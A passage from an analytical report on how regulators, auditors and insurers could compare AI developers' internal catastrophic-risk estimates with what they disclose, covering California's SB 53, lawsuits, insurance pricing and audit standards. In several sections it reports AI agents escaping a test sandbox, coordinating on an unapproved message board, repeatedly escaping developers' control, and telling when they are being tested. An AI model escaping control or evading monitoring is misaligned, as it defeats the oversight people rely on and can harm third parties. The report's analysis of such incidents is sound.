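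Some of these explanations would lead to different behavior, so OpenAI's actions help distinguish them. Commercial motives explain the July 25 decision poorly, because OpenAI had never intended to release that research model. Publicity could still explain it, since the public knew about the attack by then. A developer that wanted only to quiet its critics could drop monitoring with a 20% computing cost once they lost interest, so the longer OpenAI keeps the monitoring, the less well publicity explains it.

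An unannounced pause would be even better evidence. In the same post, thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model so it could build new safeguards, and for telling the public about it. If OpenAI paused before outsiders knew of any problem, public pressure probably wasn't the reason. Legal or commercial reasons could still explain the pause, and ruling them out would probably take a memo from the time of the decision that named the loss managers hoped to avoid.

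## California's law on frontier AI disclosures

Since the start of 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to send state officials some of what they write about the dangers of models they use internally. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it after vetoing a broader bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). These developers must also publish their own safety rules, follow them, and avoid misleading anyone about the risks that remain, but the law doesn't limit how much risk they may take.

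### Which companies and which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

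A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident of a certain size. More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property must exceed $1 billion. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
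- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 doesn't count a fall in the value of equity as damage. An accident that destroyed no property but cut the developer's market value by $200 billion would not be a catastrophe under the law. The $1 billion threshold therefore mainly measures third-party loss, which counts under securities law only to the extent that it hurts the company.

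The definition leaves out some very costly harms. A model that helped criminals carry out 10,000 unrelated thefts of $1 million each would cause $10 billion of losses, but no single incident would come near the threshold. A $5 billion attack in which a hacker directed a model step by step would probably fall outside the definition too, because a human was in charge. A developer could therefore truthfully report a low catastrophic risk while expecting misuse of its models to cause very large losses.

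SB 53 also sets no minimum probability for a material risk and no period over which to measure it. At the law's $1 billion damage threshold, a 0.1% yearly chance has an expected cost of $1 million a year, and a 5% yearly chance has an expected cost of $50 million a year. Two developers with those estimates might both call the risk material, or the developer with the 0.1% estimate might decide its risk was too small to count.

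### What a large developer has to write

Each large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Readers would therefore learn when a developer had redefined a threshold, as Anthropic did for new kinds of weapons, but the developer would not have to show its results under both definitions.

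When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

The third document is a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which a large developer sends to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Lawmakers took these assessments out of the public requirements late in the bill's passage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The change affects models such as Anthropic's Model 2. Because the company doesn't plan to release the model, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it, but it must send OES a summary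 of any assessment it makes of the catastrophic risk from using the model internally.

A developer could fulfill all these duties without writing down any probability or dollar amount. Even the state receives only a summary of the assessment.

### Three versions of one risk

Suppose a developer's researchers estimate a 2% chance per year that an unreleased model will escape control and cause more than $1 billion of damage. Investors, the public and the state might read quite different accounts of that risk.

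| Reader | Document | What it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Securities filing | A warning that models "may" act outside the company's control |
| The public | Framework, and a transparency report if the company releases the model | The method for assessing the risk, and later a rating such as "low" |
| Office of Emergency Services | Confidential summary | The 2%, or a rating based on it |

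An OES official could compare all three. Investors and the public can read only the first two, so they would not notice if the developer had called the risk "moderate" in its summary and "low" everywhere else. The official could also see whether the rating had risen since the previous quarter, or had stayed the same while the models became more capable. If several developers submitted summaries, the official could compare their ratings too. The common definition of a catastrophe would make that easier, although the developers would still be describing different models.

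Investors can't get the summaries through a records request, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. SB 53 also gives OES no explicit power to demand the assessment behind a summary, and OES must let only staff with a specific need to know see the summaries. OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and other agencies, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries, so an official who found a discrepancy might be unsure whom to tell.

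*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as an approach in which companies design their own risk management and government bodies check their claims. The law's provisions for risk management are much more developed than its provisions for checking claims. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 (California State Assembly, 2025), but the final law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

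A developer may also redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. METR found that Anthropic had removed one passage from its February report that was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. SB 53 does not list commercial sensitivity as a reason for redaction, so a developer could remove such a passage from a document the law requires only if it qualified as a trade secret or fit another permitted reason.

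Developers must keep the full text for five years, so the state could still seek it after the three-year limit on investors' claims over a prospectus has passed. But the duty covers only what a developer removed from a published document, not earlier drafts or an estimate in a budget paper that was never part of the report.

### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban covers statements to any audience, whether in a blog post or a report to the state. On a plain reading, it also covers exaggeration, such as overstating the danger to make a model sound powerful.

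The ban doesn't apply to a developer's statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An internal estimate would be evidence on both conditions. Suppose the company in the example tells the public that the risk of a catastrophe is negligible. If its executives had read the 2% estimate, they would struggle to show good faith. If they hadn't, they may have been sincere, but a court could still ask whether it was reasonable to make the claim without checking with their own researchers.

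If nobody at the company had estimated the risk, the state could not argue that the company's disclosure contradicted its own estimate. It could still argue that calling the risk negligible without assessing it was unreasonable. SB 53 may therefore do more than Rule 10b-5, which requires a guilty state of mind, to discourage companies from avoiding uncomfortable estimates. How much more depends on how courts interpret "reasonable", and no court appears to have ruled on that yet.

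The ban is less effective against vague statements. If a developer calls a risk "low" without defining the word, the claim is hard to prove false. The developer could also omit the probability, provided that the omission didn't make the rest of what it said misleading.

### A $1 million penalty

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalty, which depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The California State Assembly analysis shows that the maximum was $10 million before the late amendments, but even that is small compared with what a developer has at stake.

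| Amount | Dollars | Multiple of the top penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One day of OpenAI's review of old tests | More than $500,000 | About 0.5 |
| Property damage above which an incident can be catastrophic | $1 billion | 1,000 |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 1,500 |
| Three months of Anthropic's sales | About $17 billion | 17,000 |
| Anthropic's value at its listing price | About $1.5 trillion | 1.5 million |

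At the rate in the table, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Suppose a misleading statement lets a developer avoid a delay that would cost it $500 million in profit. If the state proved ten violations and won the maximum for each, the company would pay $10 million and still be $490 million better off. The penalty alone would deter it only if a court counted at least 500 violations. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might treat a false sentence repeated in many places as one violation or as many.

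However, a lawsuit could cost the developer much more than the penalty. The state could ask for internal documents, and if they showed that executives knew of a much higher estimate than the one disclosed, investors and victims could use them in their own cases. For a company that has written estimates down, this risk is probably a stronger reason to be careful than the penalty.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

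A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
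- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents and a break-in at another company, but Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The first three categories require harm that nobody has alleged in this case. The fourth is more debatable, because the agents used an unapproved message board and got out of the sandbox. Lawyers could argue over whether OpenAI's test of hacking ability was also a test designed to make the models deceive it. The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from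 clear" whether existing incident laws covered the breach.

A firm deadline could have led OpenAI to disclose the Medicare breach sooner. Its security team had recorded the breach by August 12, and 15 days from then would have ended on August 27, two weeks before OpenAI told anyone in Australia. But the breach probably didn't qualify either, because it involved no death or injury. The 15 days also start only when a developer discovers an incident, so the law shortens the disclosure lag but doesn't directly address the detection lag.

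In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This requirement could shorten the detection lag.

### Employees who know more than the report

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. A large developer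 must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

These protections suit a safety researcher who sees that a published rating is lower than the one in the full assessment. They are much less suited to an accountant who has calculated what a disaster would cost the company, because the accountant's job doesn't cover safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the accountant for reporting a suspected violation, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that involved no violation. SB 53's own protections also don't cover contractors or leaks to journalists. Meta's figures became public through such a leak.

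### Complaints and lawsuits so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated, as a precaution, as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its own framework required at that level. OpenAI said it had complied because it interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

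Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it doesn't appear to have brought a case over the model. The dispute was about the wording of OpenAI's framework. If an ambiguous sentence can lead to an accusation, a developer has an incentive to promise less next time, which SB 53 would allow as long as the developer published the change.

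California's much larger case uses other laws. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, and the complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The complaint thus alleges a gap between what the company knew and what it disclosed, but about its safeguards rather than an estimate of cost.

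The investigation has already made public that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. Outsiders cannot calculate a rate without knowing the number of tests.

In its complaint, the state describes OpenAI's response to its subpoenas as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had been open about its efforts to fix it, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled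 on the allegations. If the state's account is right, even an attorney general with subpoenas can struggle to obtain internal records, while an OES official has only the summaries.

The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But the state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more than either penalty.

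The advocacy groups' suit against Anthropic, filed four days earlier, also names Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Private groups can't recover SB 53's penalties, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same unfair competition statute as the state. The groups want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Because they want an order rather than damages, they may never have to estimate what the danger would cost.

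From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) must produce an annual report on critical safety incidents, and the attorney general must produce one on whistleblowers' reports. Both reports will combine cases and remove names, so readers won't be able to match an incident to a developer's filing. Neither report has to cover the confidential risk summaries.

### Other laws and the White House accord

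New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's law. The New York and Illinois laws and three other measures differ in whether an auditor or official could demand a developer's internal estimate of risk costs.

| Measure | Main check on developers | Could an auditor demand an internal estimate? |
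|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Reports on each model to the EU's AI Office | An outside evaluator could not, but EU officials could |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published frameworks and incident reports, from 2027 | No, because it relies on disclosure and not audits |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Probably, if the audit depended on it |
| California's AB 1405 | A state registry of AI auditors | No, because registration gives no right to a developer's records |
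| White House accord | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Only if the company agreed |

The European code comes closest to requiring the kind of estimate an analyst would want. Developers can choose to use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk they identify, and to document the results for the AI Office. They may give the probability as a range of percentages and the severity as a range of euros, which is close to an expected-cost estimate, or they may use words such as "unlikely" and "high".

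Under the Act itself, EU officials can request further documents from a developer. If the developer supplies misleading ones, they can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $60 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion, or 1,800 times California's top penalty for one violation.

In Illinois, the estimates auditors can obtain will depend largely on what the audits cover. An auditor checking whether a developer followed its own framework could reasonably ask for any estimate the framework relies on. The auditor would have a weaker claim to a forecast the finance department made for an insurance application, even if it was the only figure in dollars.

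President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House accord in September 2026. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and that nobody can enforce it in court. A company could say it had an external auditor whether it showed that auditor all of its internal estimates or none of them.

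## Insurance as a substitute for a market price

State officials rarely have the power to demand a developer's internal estimate, but an insurer can withhold a policy until the developer answers its questions. A premium based on those answers could stand in for the missing market price. This only works if insurers cover the harms in question, and so far they sell very little such cover.

### How much cover exists

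Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, either because it lacks the money to pay the claims or because it lacks expertise, according to CBS News. If insurers don't have the expertise to work out what to charge, the price of even a small policy would be a poor guide to the risk. Anthropic also called the market for AI insurance "nascent and evolving", National Law Review reports.

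The warning gives only a rough idea of the losses Anthropic has in mind. American property and casualty insurers hold roughly $1 trillion of capital, but they need it for storms, car crashes and everything else they cover, and would commit only a small part to one AI company. Anthropic could therefore have been thinking of a $10 billion loss or a $10 trillion one.

People in the insurance business have not disputed Anthropic's warning. The cyber insurance chief at Liberty called it "a signal", according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs Testudo, a seller of AI insurance through the Lloyd's of London market, said the biggest AI companies would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth", according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

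The policies on sale are far smaller. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. OpenAI had secured about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which cites the Financial Times. That is less than a third of California's $1 billion property-damage threshold for a catastrophic incident. No later figure for OpenAI's cover appears to be public.

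Some policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the buyer can't explain, according to Bloomberg Law. Nobody can fully explain how a frontier model reaches its answers, so that exclusion could apply to most of what a frontier developer sells. A low premium for such a policy might mean only that the insurer expects to pay for very little.

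### What the count of exclusions shows

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk sits in ordinary business policies that neither include nor exclude it, Hindustan Times reports. Insurers have started to remove this "silent" cover. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the US market, published six forms for excluding generative AI.

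Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 state-level records of such exclusions by July 31, 2026, of which 2,369 were already in force. Bloomberg Law describes the 2,369 as exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies, but by Rosanes's account insurers had filed many more, for several kinds of policy.

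The broadest standard form excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury that arise from generative AI. California defines a catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage, so this form would remove cover for the harms that most concern the state. Cyber insurance is unlikely to fill the gap, because it usually excludes bodily injury and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. The insurer W. R. Berkley goes further than the standard forms and excludes the "use, deployment, or development" of AI by anyone, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That exclusion would leave an AI developer with almost no cover for its main business.

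The count probably exaggerates how far insurers have retreated. An insurer that files in 40 states presumably adds at least 40 records, and a filing allows the insurer to use the exclusion but doesn't require it to. AIG adopts the standard forms automatically, and it said in late 2025 that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, according to Futurism's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has threatened to move clients away from insurers that impose the exclusions.

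An insurer that excludes a risk has declined to price it. The insurer may think claims are very likely, or it may have no idea how likely they are, and an analyst can't tell which. The exclusions therefore show that insurers are uneasy but don't give a probability.

### From a premium to a probability

When an insurer does quote a price, an analyst can work backward from it. An insurer estimates the claims it expects to pay and multiplies them by a margin to cover its expenses, its capital and its profit. Reversing those steps gives:

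expected claims = premium ÷ margin

highest possible chance of a loss that uses up the limit = expected claims ÷ limit

Suppose a developer pays $6 million a year for $100 million of cover, and the insurer charges 1.5 times expected claims. The insurer then expects to pay $4 million a year. If every claim were for the full $100 million, the yearly chance of one would be 4%. If the insurer expects $2 million of the $4 million to go to smaller claims, the chance of a full claim falls to 2%.

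The premium doesn't reflect damage above the policy limit, since the insurer would pay $100 million whether an incident caused $100 million or $5 trillion in damage. But large companies often buy cover in layers, and separate prices for each layer give more information than a single price. Suppose the developer splits the same $100 million of cover between two insurers, each with the same margin.

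| Layer | Premium | Expected claims | What the price implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $50 million of loss | $4.5 million | $3 million | At most a 6% chance of a loss above $50 million |
| Next $50 million | $1.5 million | $1 million | At least a 2% chance of a loss above $50 million, and at most a 2% chance of one that reaches $100 million |

The total premium hasn't changed, but the highest possible chance of a $100 million loss has fallen from 4% to 2%, and the chance of a loss above $50 million must be between 2% and 6%. A developer's private estimate of 15% would conflict with these prices.

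The margin is the weakest input. If it were 3 instead of 1.5, the single policy would imply $2 million of expected claims and a maximum of 2%. Insurers seldom publish their margins, and they usually charge more when they are unsure of the risk, so a high premium may reflect their uncertainty as much as the risk itself.

The premium may also reflect a different event or period from the developer's estimate. Liability insurance pays what the developer legally owes, so the premium reflects part of the company's loss and not the damage to everyone else. Many of the policies AI companies buy are "claims-made", meaning they cover claims people bring during the policy year, even over earlier conduct. David Halbreich, a lawyer at Reed Smith who represents policyholders, explains in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) that some policies exclude conduct before a set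 date. A 2027 premium could therefore depend on what a developer's models did in 2025. It would leave out most of the harm they might do in late 2027, because victims would not sue until later.

Even a change in price can be hard to interpret. Sellers reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for directors-and-officers insurance, which protects executives who are sued over how they run a company. These costs normally rise when a company lists its shares, because more people can then sue. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that insurers think Anthropic's models have become more dangerous.

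A developer's response to a quote gives some evidence of its beliefs. If it cares only about expected cost and turns down the $6 million policy, it presumably expects claims of less than $6 million a year. Buying it reveals less, because companies have other reasons to want cover. For example, Hindustan Times reports that insurers are selling AI policies partly as a way for developers to reassure regulators and investors.

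### Developers that insure themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic have both considered paying large claims with investors' money, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has spent very little of the $141 billion that thezvi says it raised, so it has plenty available. Outsiders learn almost nothing about risk from such a plan, because the company can spend the same money on chips or salaries.

OpenAI has also discussed creating a captive, an insurer that a business owns to insure itself, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη πιέζει τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς να «οχυρωθούν»*. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for internet-era liabilities. A captive charges its owner a premium and holds reserves against claims, and regulators generally expect an actuary to review those reserves. It would therefore need a written estimate of expected losses in dollars, which no frontier developer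 appears to have made public.

The captive's premium would be an unusually complete internal estimate of risk costs. It would not be a market price, since the developer would be on both sides of the deal. An auditor looking for a developer's private figures should ask early whether the developer has a captive.

### Insurance applications as evidence

Insurers now ask AI companies for model cards, test results, records of bias testing and descriptions of how people supervise the systems. The developer answers privately, on a known date, and the insurer may refuse to pay if the answers are false. Few internal documents have all these features, so insurance applications are valuable to an auditor even though they rarely contain a probability.

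Suppose a developer told its insurer in March that agents had left their test environment eight times in the past year, then told investors in April that agents "could" do so. Both documents describe the same event, and the same party would bear the loss. The auditor would have good reason to ask why the developer told only the insurer that this had already happened.

Applicants want a low premium, so their applications are more likely to understate a risk than to exaggerate it. If an application still describes more danger than the company's public documents do, the company will find the difference hard to explain. An auditor learns little from an application that describes less danger, because the wish for a low premium could account for the difference.

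The threat of losing cover may give a developer little reason to answer an insurer's questions honestly. A $300 million policy is equal to only 0.03% of the value of a developer worth $1 trillion. Executives have more at stake in directors-and-officers insurance, because without it they might have to pay claims themselves.

Halbreich advises policyholders to weaken the threat further by seeking terms under which only knowing and material misstatements count, and under which a misstatement cannot cancel the whole policy. He also points out that a risk manager can more easily confirm which rules a company has than whether staff follow them, and suggests limiting the statement to what the manager personally knows. This is sensible advice for a client, but it gives an auditor less information to rely on. A developer could truthfully tell its insurer that it requires monitoring of all agents while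 some ran unmonitored, as some of Anthropic's did in the case described in its August risk report.

The internal records used to prepare an insurance application may be more useful than the application itself. Halbreich suggests that risk managers start several months before a policy renews and ask each product team what it is running and what it plans to test or release in the coming year. A team's reply to a colleague is likely to be more candid than a statement that lawyers have narrowed, so an auditor should request the teams' replies as well as the application.

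Insurance can also discourage people from keeping records. David Sacks, a member of a new White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer might in some circumstances deny directors-and-officers cover because of a safety issue that staff had reported internally under the White House accord. Sacks saw this as a way to give the voluntary accord some force, but it could also give executives a personal reason to want such issues left unrecorded.

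### Can insurers price AI risk?

Those who think insurers can price AI risk argue that most of the harms are familiar. Digi24 reports that Jaymin Kim, a specialist in emerging technology at Marsh, told CNBC that AI is a technology through which known kinds of damage occur, rather than a separate category of risk. If so, insurers can start from decades of claims over data breaches, defective products and professional mistakes.

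Insurers can also run tests instead of waiting for a long record of losses. They often price AI policies by simulating how frequently a system makes errors, which Hindustan Times calls "a de facto audit" of the technology. If an AI customer service agent makes a costly mistake in 3 of 10,000 simulated conversations, at an average cost of $500 per mistake, the expected cost is 15 cents a conversation. With millions of real conversations a month, the insurer would soon find out if that estimate was wrong.

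The history of cyber insurance supports this view. According to National Law Review, ordinary policies first covered cyberattacks without mentioning them, then insurers excluded them, and a separate market developed. AI insurance seems to be following the same path, although Rosanes notes that businesses could already buy separate cyber policies when the standard exclusions were introduced. Trades Coverage found no comparable AI product for contractors from insurers licensed in their states.

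People who think insurers cannot price the risk worry most about many customers suffering losses at once. Kevin Kalinich, a managing director at Aon, said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, and so expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, the total will almost never exceed $140 million. But if a single failure in a model that every business uses causes all the claims, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other year.

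Expected claims are the same in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs about $10 billion of capital. If investors want 8% a year for putting that money at risk, their return adds $800 million to the premium, bringing it to at least $900 million. An analyst who assumed that the premium was 1.5 times expected claims would infer claims of $600 million, six times the true figure. Probabilities of loss inferred from premiums for correlated risks can therefore be much too high, even when the insurer has estimated the probability correctly.

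Insurers also struggle to know what they are covering. Zurich North America told CNBC that AI changes quickly and that companies can't always identify every task their employees use it for. A test result may no longer apply once the developer updates the model. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, as METR pointed out in its review of Anthropic's report, so tests are less reliable for deliberate misbehavior than for ordinary errors.

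The case for using insurance prices is convincing for frequent errors that cost thousands or even millions of dollars, but much weaker for catastrophes. Even the mature cyber market is little help with catastrophes, because Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from cyber policies since 2023. Premiums might therefore help check a developer's estimates of losses up to a few hundred million dollars. Larger estimates, where a gap between internal and disclosed figures would matter most, need a different source of prices.

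### Catastrophe bonds and prediction markets

A catastrophe bond lets investors take on a risk that insurers don't want to keep. Investors put money into a trust and earn a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens before the bond ends, the money goes to the insurer or company that issued the bond. Otherwise, the investors get it back. Insurers have used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes since the 1990s, and in 2023 the insurer Beazley sold the first one for cyberattacks, worth $45 million.

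The main advantage of catastrophe bonds for measuring AI risk is that the issuer can choose the trigger. A bond could pay out when an AI incident causes more than $1 billion of property damage, whether or not the developer owes anyone compensation. Unlike a liability premium, its price would then reflect the chance of a large third-party loss. As with Anthropic's ordinary debt, the extra interest would set an upper limit on the yearly chance of such a loss. That limit would be about 6% if the bond paid 6 percentage points more than safe government debt.

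Investors might believe the chance was far lower. They like hurricane bonds partly because storms seldom move the stock market, whereas an AI disaster might wipe out the value of their technology shares in the same week. They would want extra interest for that added risk. They would also want to know who decides whether a model caused the damage, which could take years to settle after a cyberattack.

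Prediction markets offer a simpler price. A contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents suggests a probability of about 10%. These markets already cover AI companies. Before Anthropic's shares were listed, thezvi used them to estimate that weak third-quarter revenue had cut the company's value by about 4%. Contracts on damage above $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion would show how much less likely traders thought larger losses were.

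Prediction markets are least reliable for small probabilities. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens trades at 4 cents. A trader who noticed the error could pay 96 cents for the opposite bet, which would be worth 99 cents on average. That is a return of 3.1%, less than the 4.5% the trader might earn on government bonds, so the price could stay four times too high. The distortion shrinks if the market pays interest on deposits. However, no arrangement would make a market on human extinction reliable, because traders who correctly bet on extinction could not collect.

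A developer's employees know more than outsiders about its safeguards, but they might also be unable to trade on that knowledge. Betting on the developer's next accident could breach their contracts or the law, and it would give them a reason to let the accident happen.

### The nuclear industry's liability cap

The Price-Anderson Act caps nuclear operators' liability, which is now funded in two layers. Operators buy $500 million of insurance for each large site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes afterward, up to a total of about $16 billion. Hindustan Times reports that some people in the insurance and AI industries want the US government to provide a similar backstop for AI liability.

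A shared fund of this kind would give each developer a reason to care about its competitors' safeguards. It would also pay victims more reliably than a bankrupt company could. But it would make risk harder to measure. Nuclear operators pay nothing into the shared layer until an accident happens, so that layer has no premium that could be used to infer a probability. If an AI disaster cost $5 trillion and the cap were $16 billion, more than 99% of the damage would be above the cap, and nobody would need to insure it. Premiums could also fall after a cap took effect even if the danger stayed the same, so analysts would have to interpret them carefully.

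The government could charge developers for the protection, and the charge would then be a public price for part of the risk. Congress tried this in 1957, when the government promised to cover up to $500 million of nuclear damage beyond private insurance and charged reactor operators $30 a year for each megawatt of thermal capacity. The operator of a 3,000-megawatt reactor would have paid $90,000 a year, or 0.018% of the $500 million. If the fee had reflected the risk, that would imply a yearly chance of a full payout of about one in 5,600. But Congress based the fee on capacity alone, so operators paid the same for a dangerous reactor as for a well-run one of the same size.

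## A procedure for measuring the gap

Insurance premiums may help check a developer's estimates of losses up to a few hundred million dollars. For larger losses, someone has to read the developer's own figures and compare them with its disclosures. Financial auditors do similar work when a company values something that nobody trades, and an AI auditor could borrow much of their method.

### How auditors test an estimate

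Accounting rules sort fair values, which are estimates of what an asset would sell for, into three levels. A Level 1 value comes from quoted prices for the identical asset, such as the share price of a listed company. A Level 2 value comes from other market information, such as the price of a similar bond. A Level 3 value depends on inputs that can't be observed in a market, such as a forecast of a start-up's sales. An estimate of what an AI disaster would cost depends almost entirely on Level 3 inputs.

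The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under PCAOB's *AS 2501*, an auditor can check a company's estimate by examining how the company made it, making an independent estimate, looking at what happened afterward, or combining these approaches. IAASB's *ISA 540 Flowchart Three Testing Approaches* shows the same choices under ISA 540, the international standard.

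An auditor who examines the company's process checks its method, its data and its main assumptions. An assumption needs particular attention if a small change in it would greatly affect the result, if managers could easily bias it, or if it rests on unobservable data. A developer's probability for a biological disaster meets all three conditions. The Australian version of ISA 540, published by the country's auditing standards board (AUASB), also requires auditors to check whether an assumption agrees with related assumptions elsewhere in the business. Under that rule, an auditor would have asked why one part of Exxon expected carbon to cost $80 a ton and another expected $4.86.

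An independent estimate can be a range if it includes only reasonable outcomes and the auditor has evidence for it. Suppose an auditor thinks a lawsuit will cost a company between $80 million and $120 million, and the company has recorded $70 million. Under PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the misstatement is $10 million, the difference between the recorded amount and the closest reasonable figure. If the company had recorded $80 million, there would ordinarily be no misstatement.

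That rule is lenient, so auditors also look for bias across estimates. If the company faced ten such lawsuits and recorded $80 million for each, every figure would be reasonable. But if the auditor's best estimate was $100 million each, the total would be $200 million too low. The auditor would then have to consider whether managers were choosing the end of each range that favored the company.

Later events can also show whether an estimate was sound. If the company settles one of the lawsuits for $110 million two months after the accounts close, the settlement suggests that $80 million was too low. A much later settlement would be weaker evidence, because conditions may have changed. ISA 540 also requires auditors to review how earlier estimates turned out, which is a form of backtest. This review is meant to find where the current accounts might be wrong, not to criticize judgments that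 were reasonable given what was known at the time.

### How well the method works

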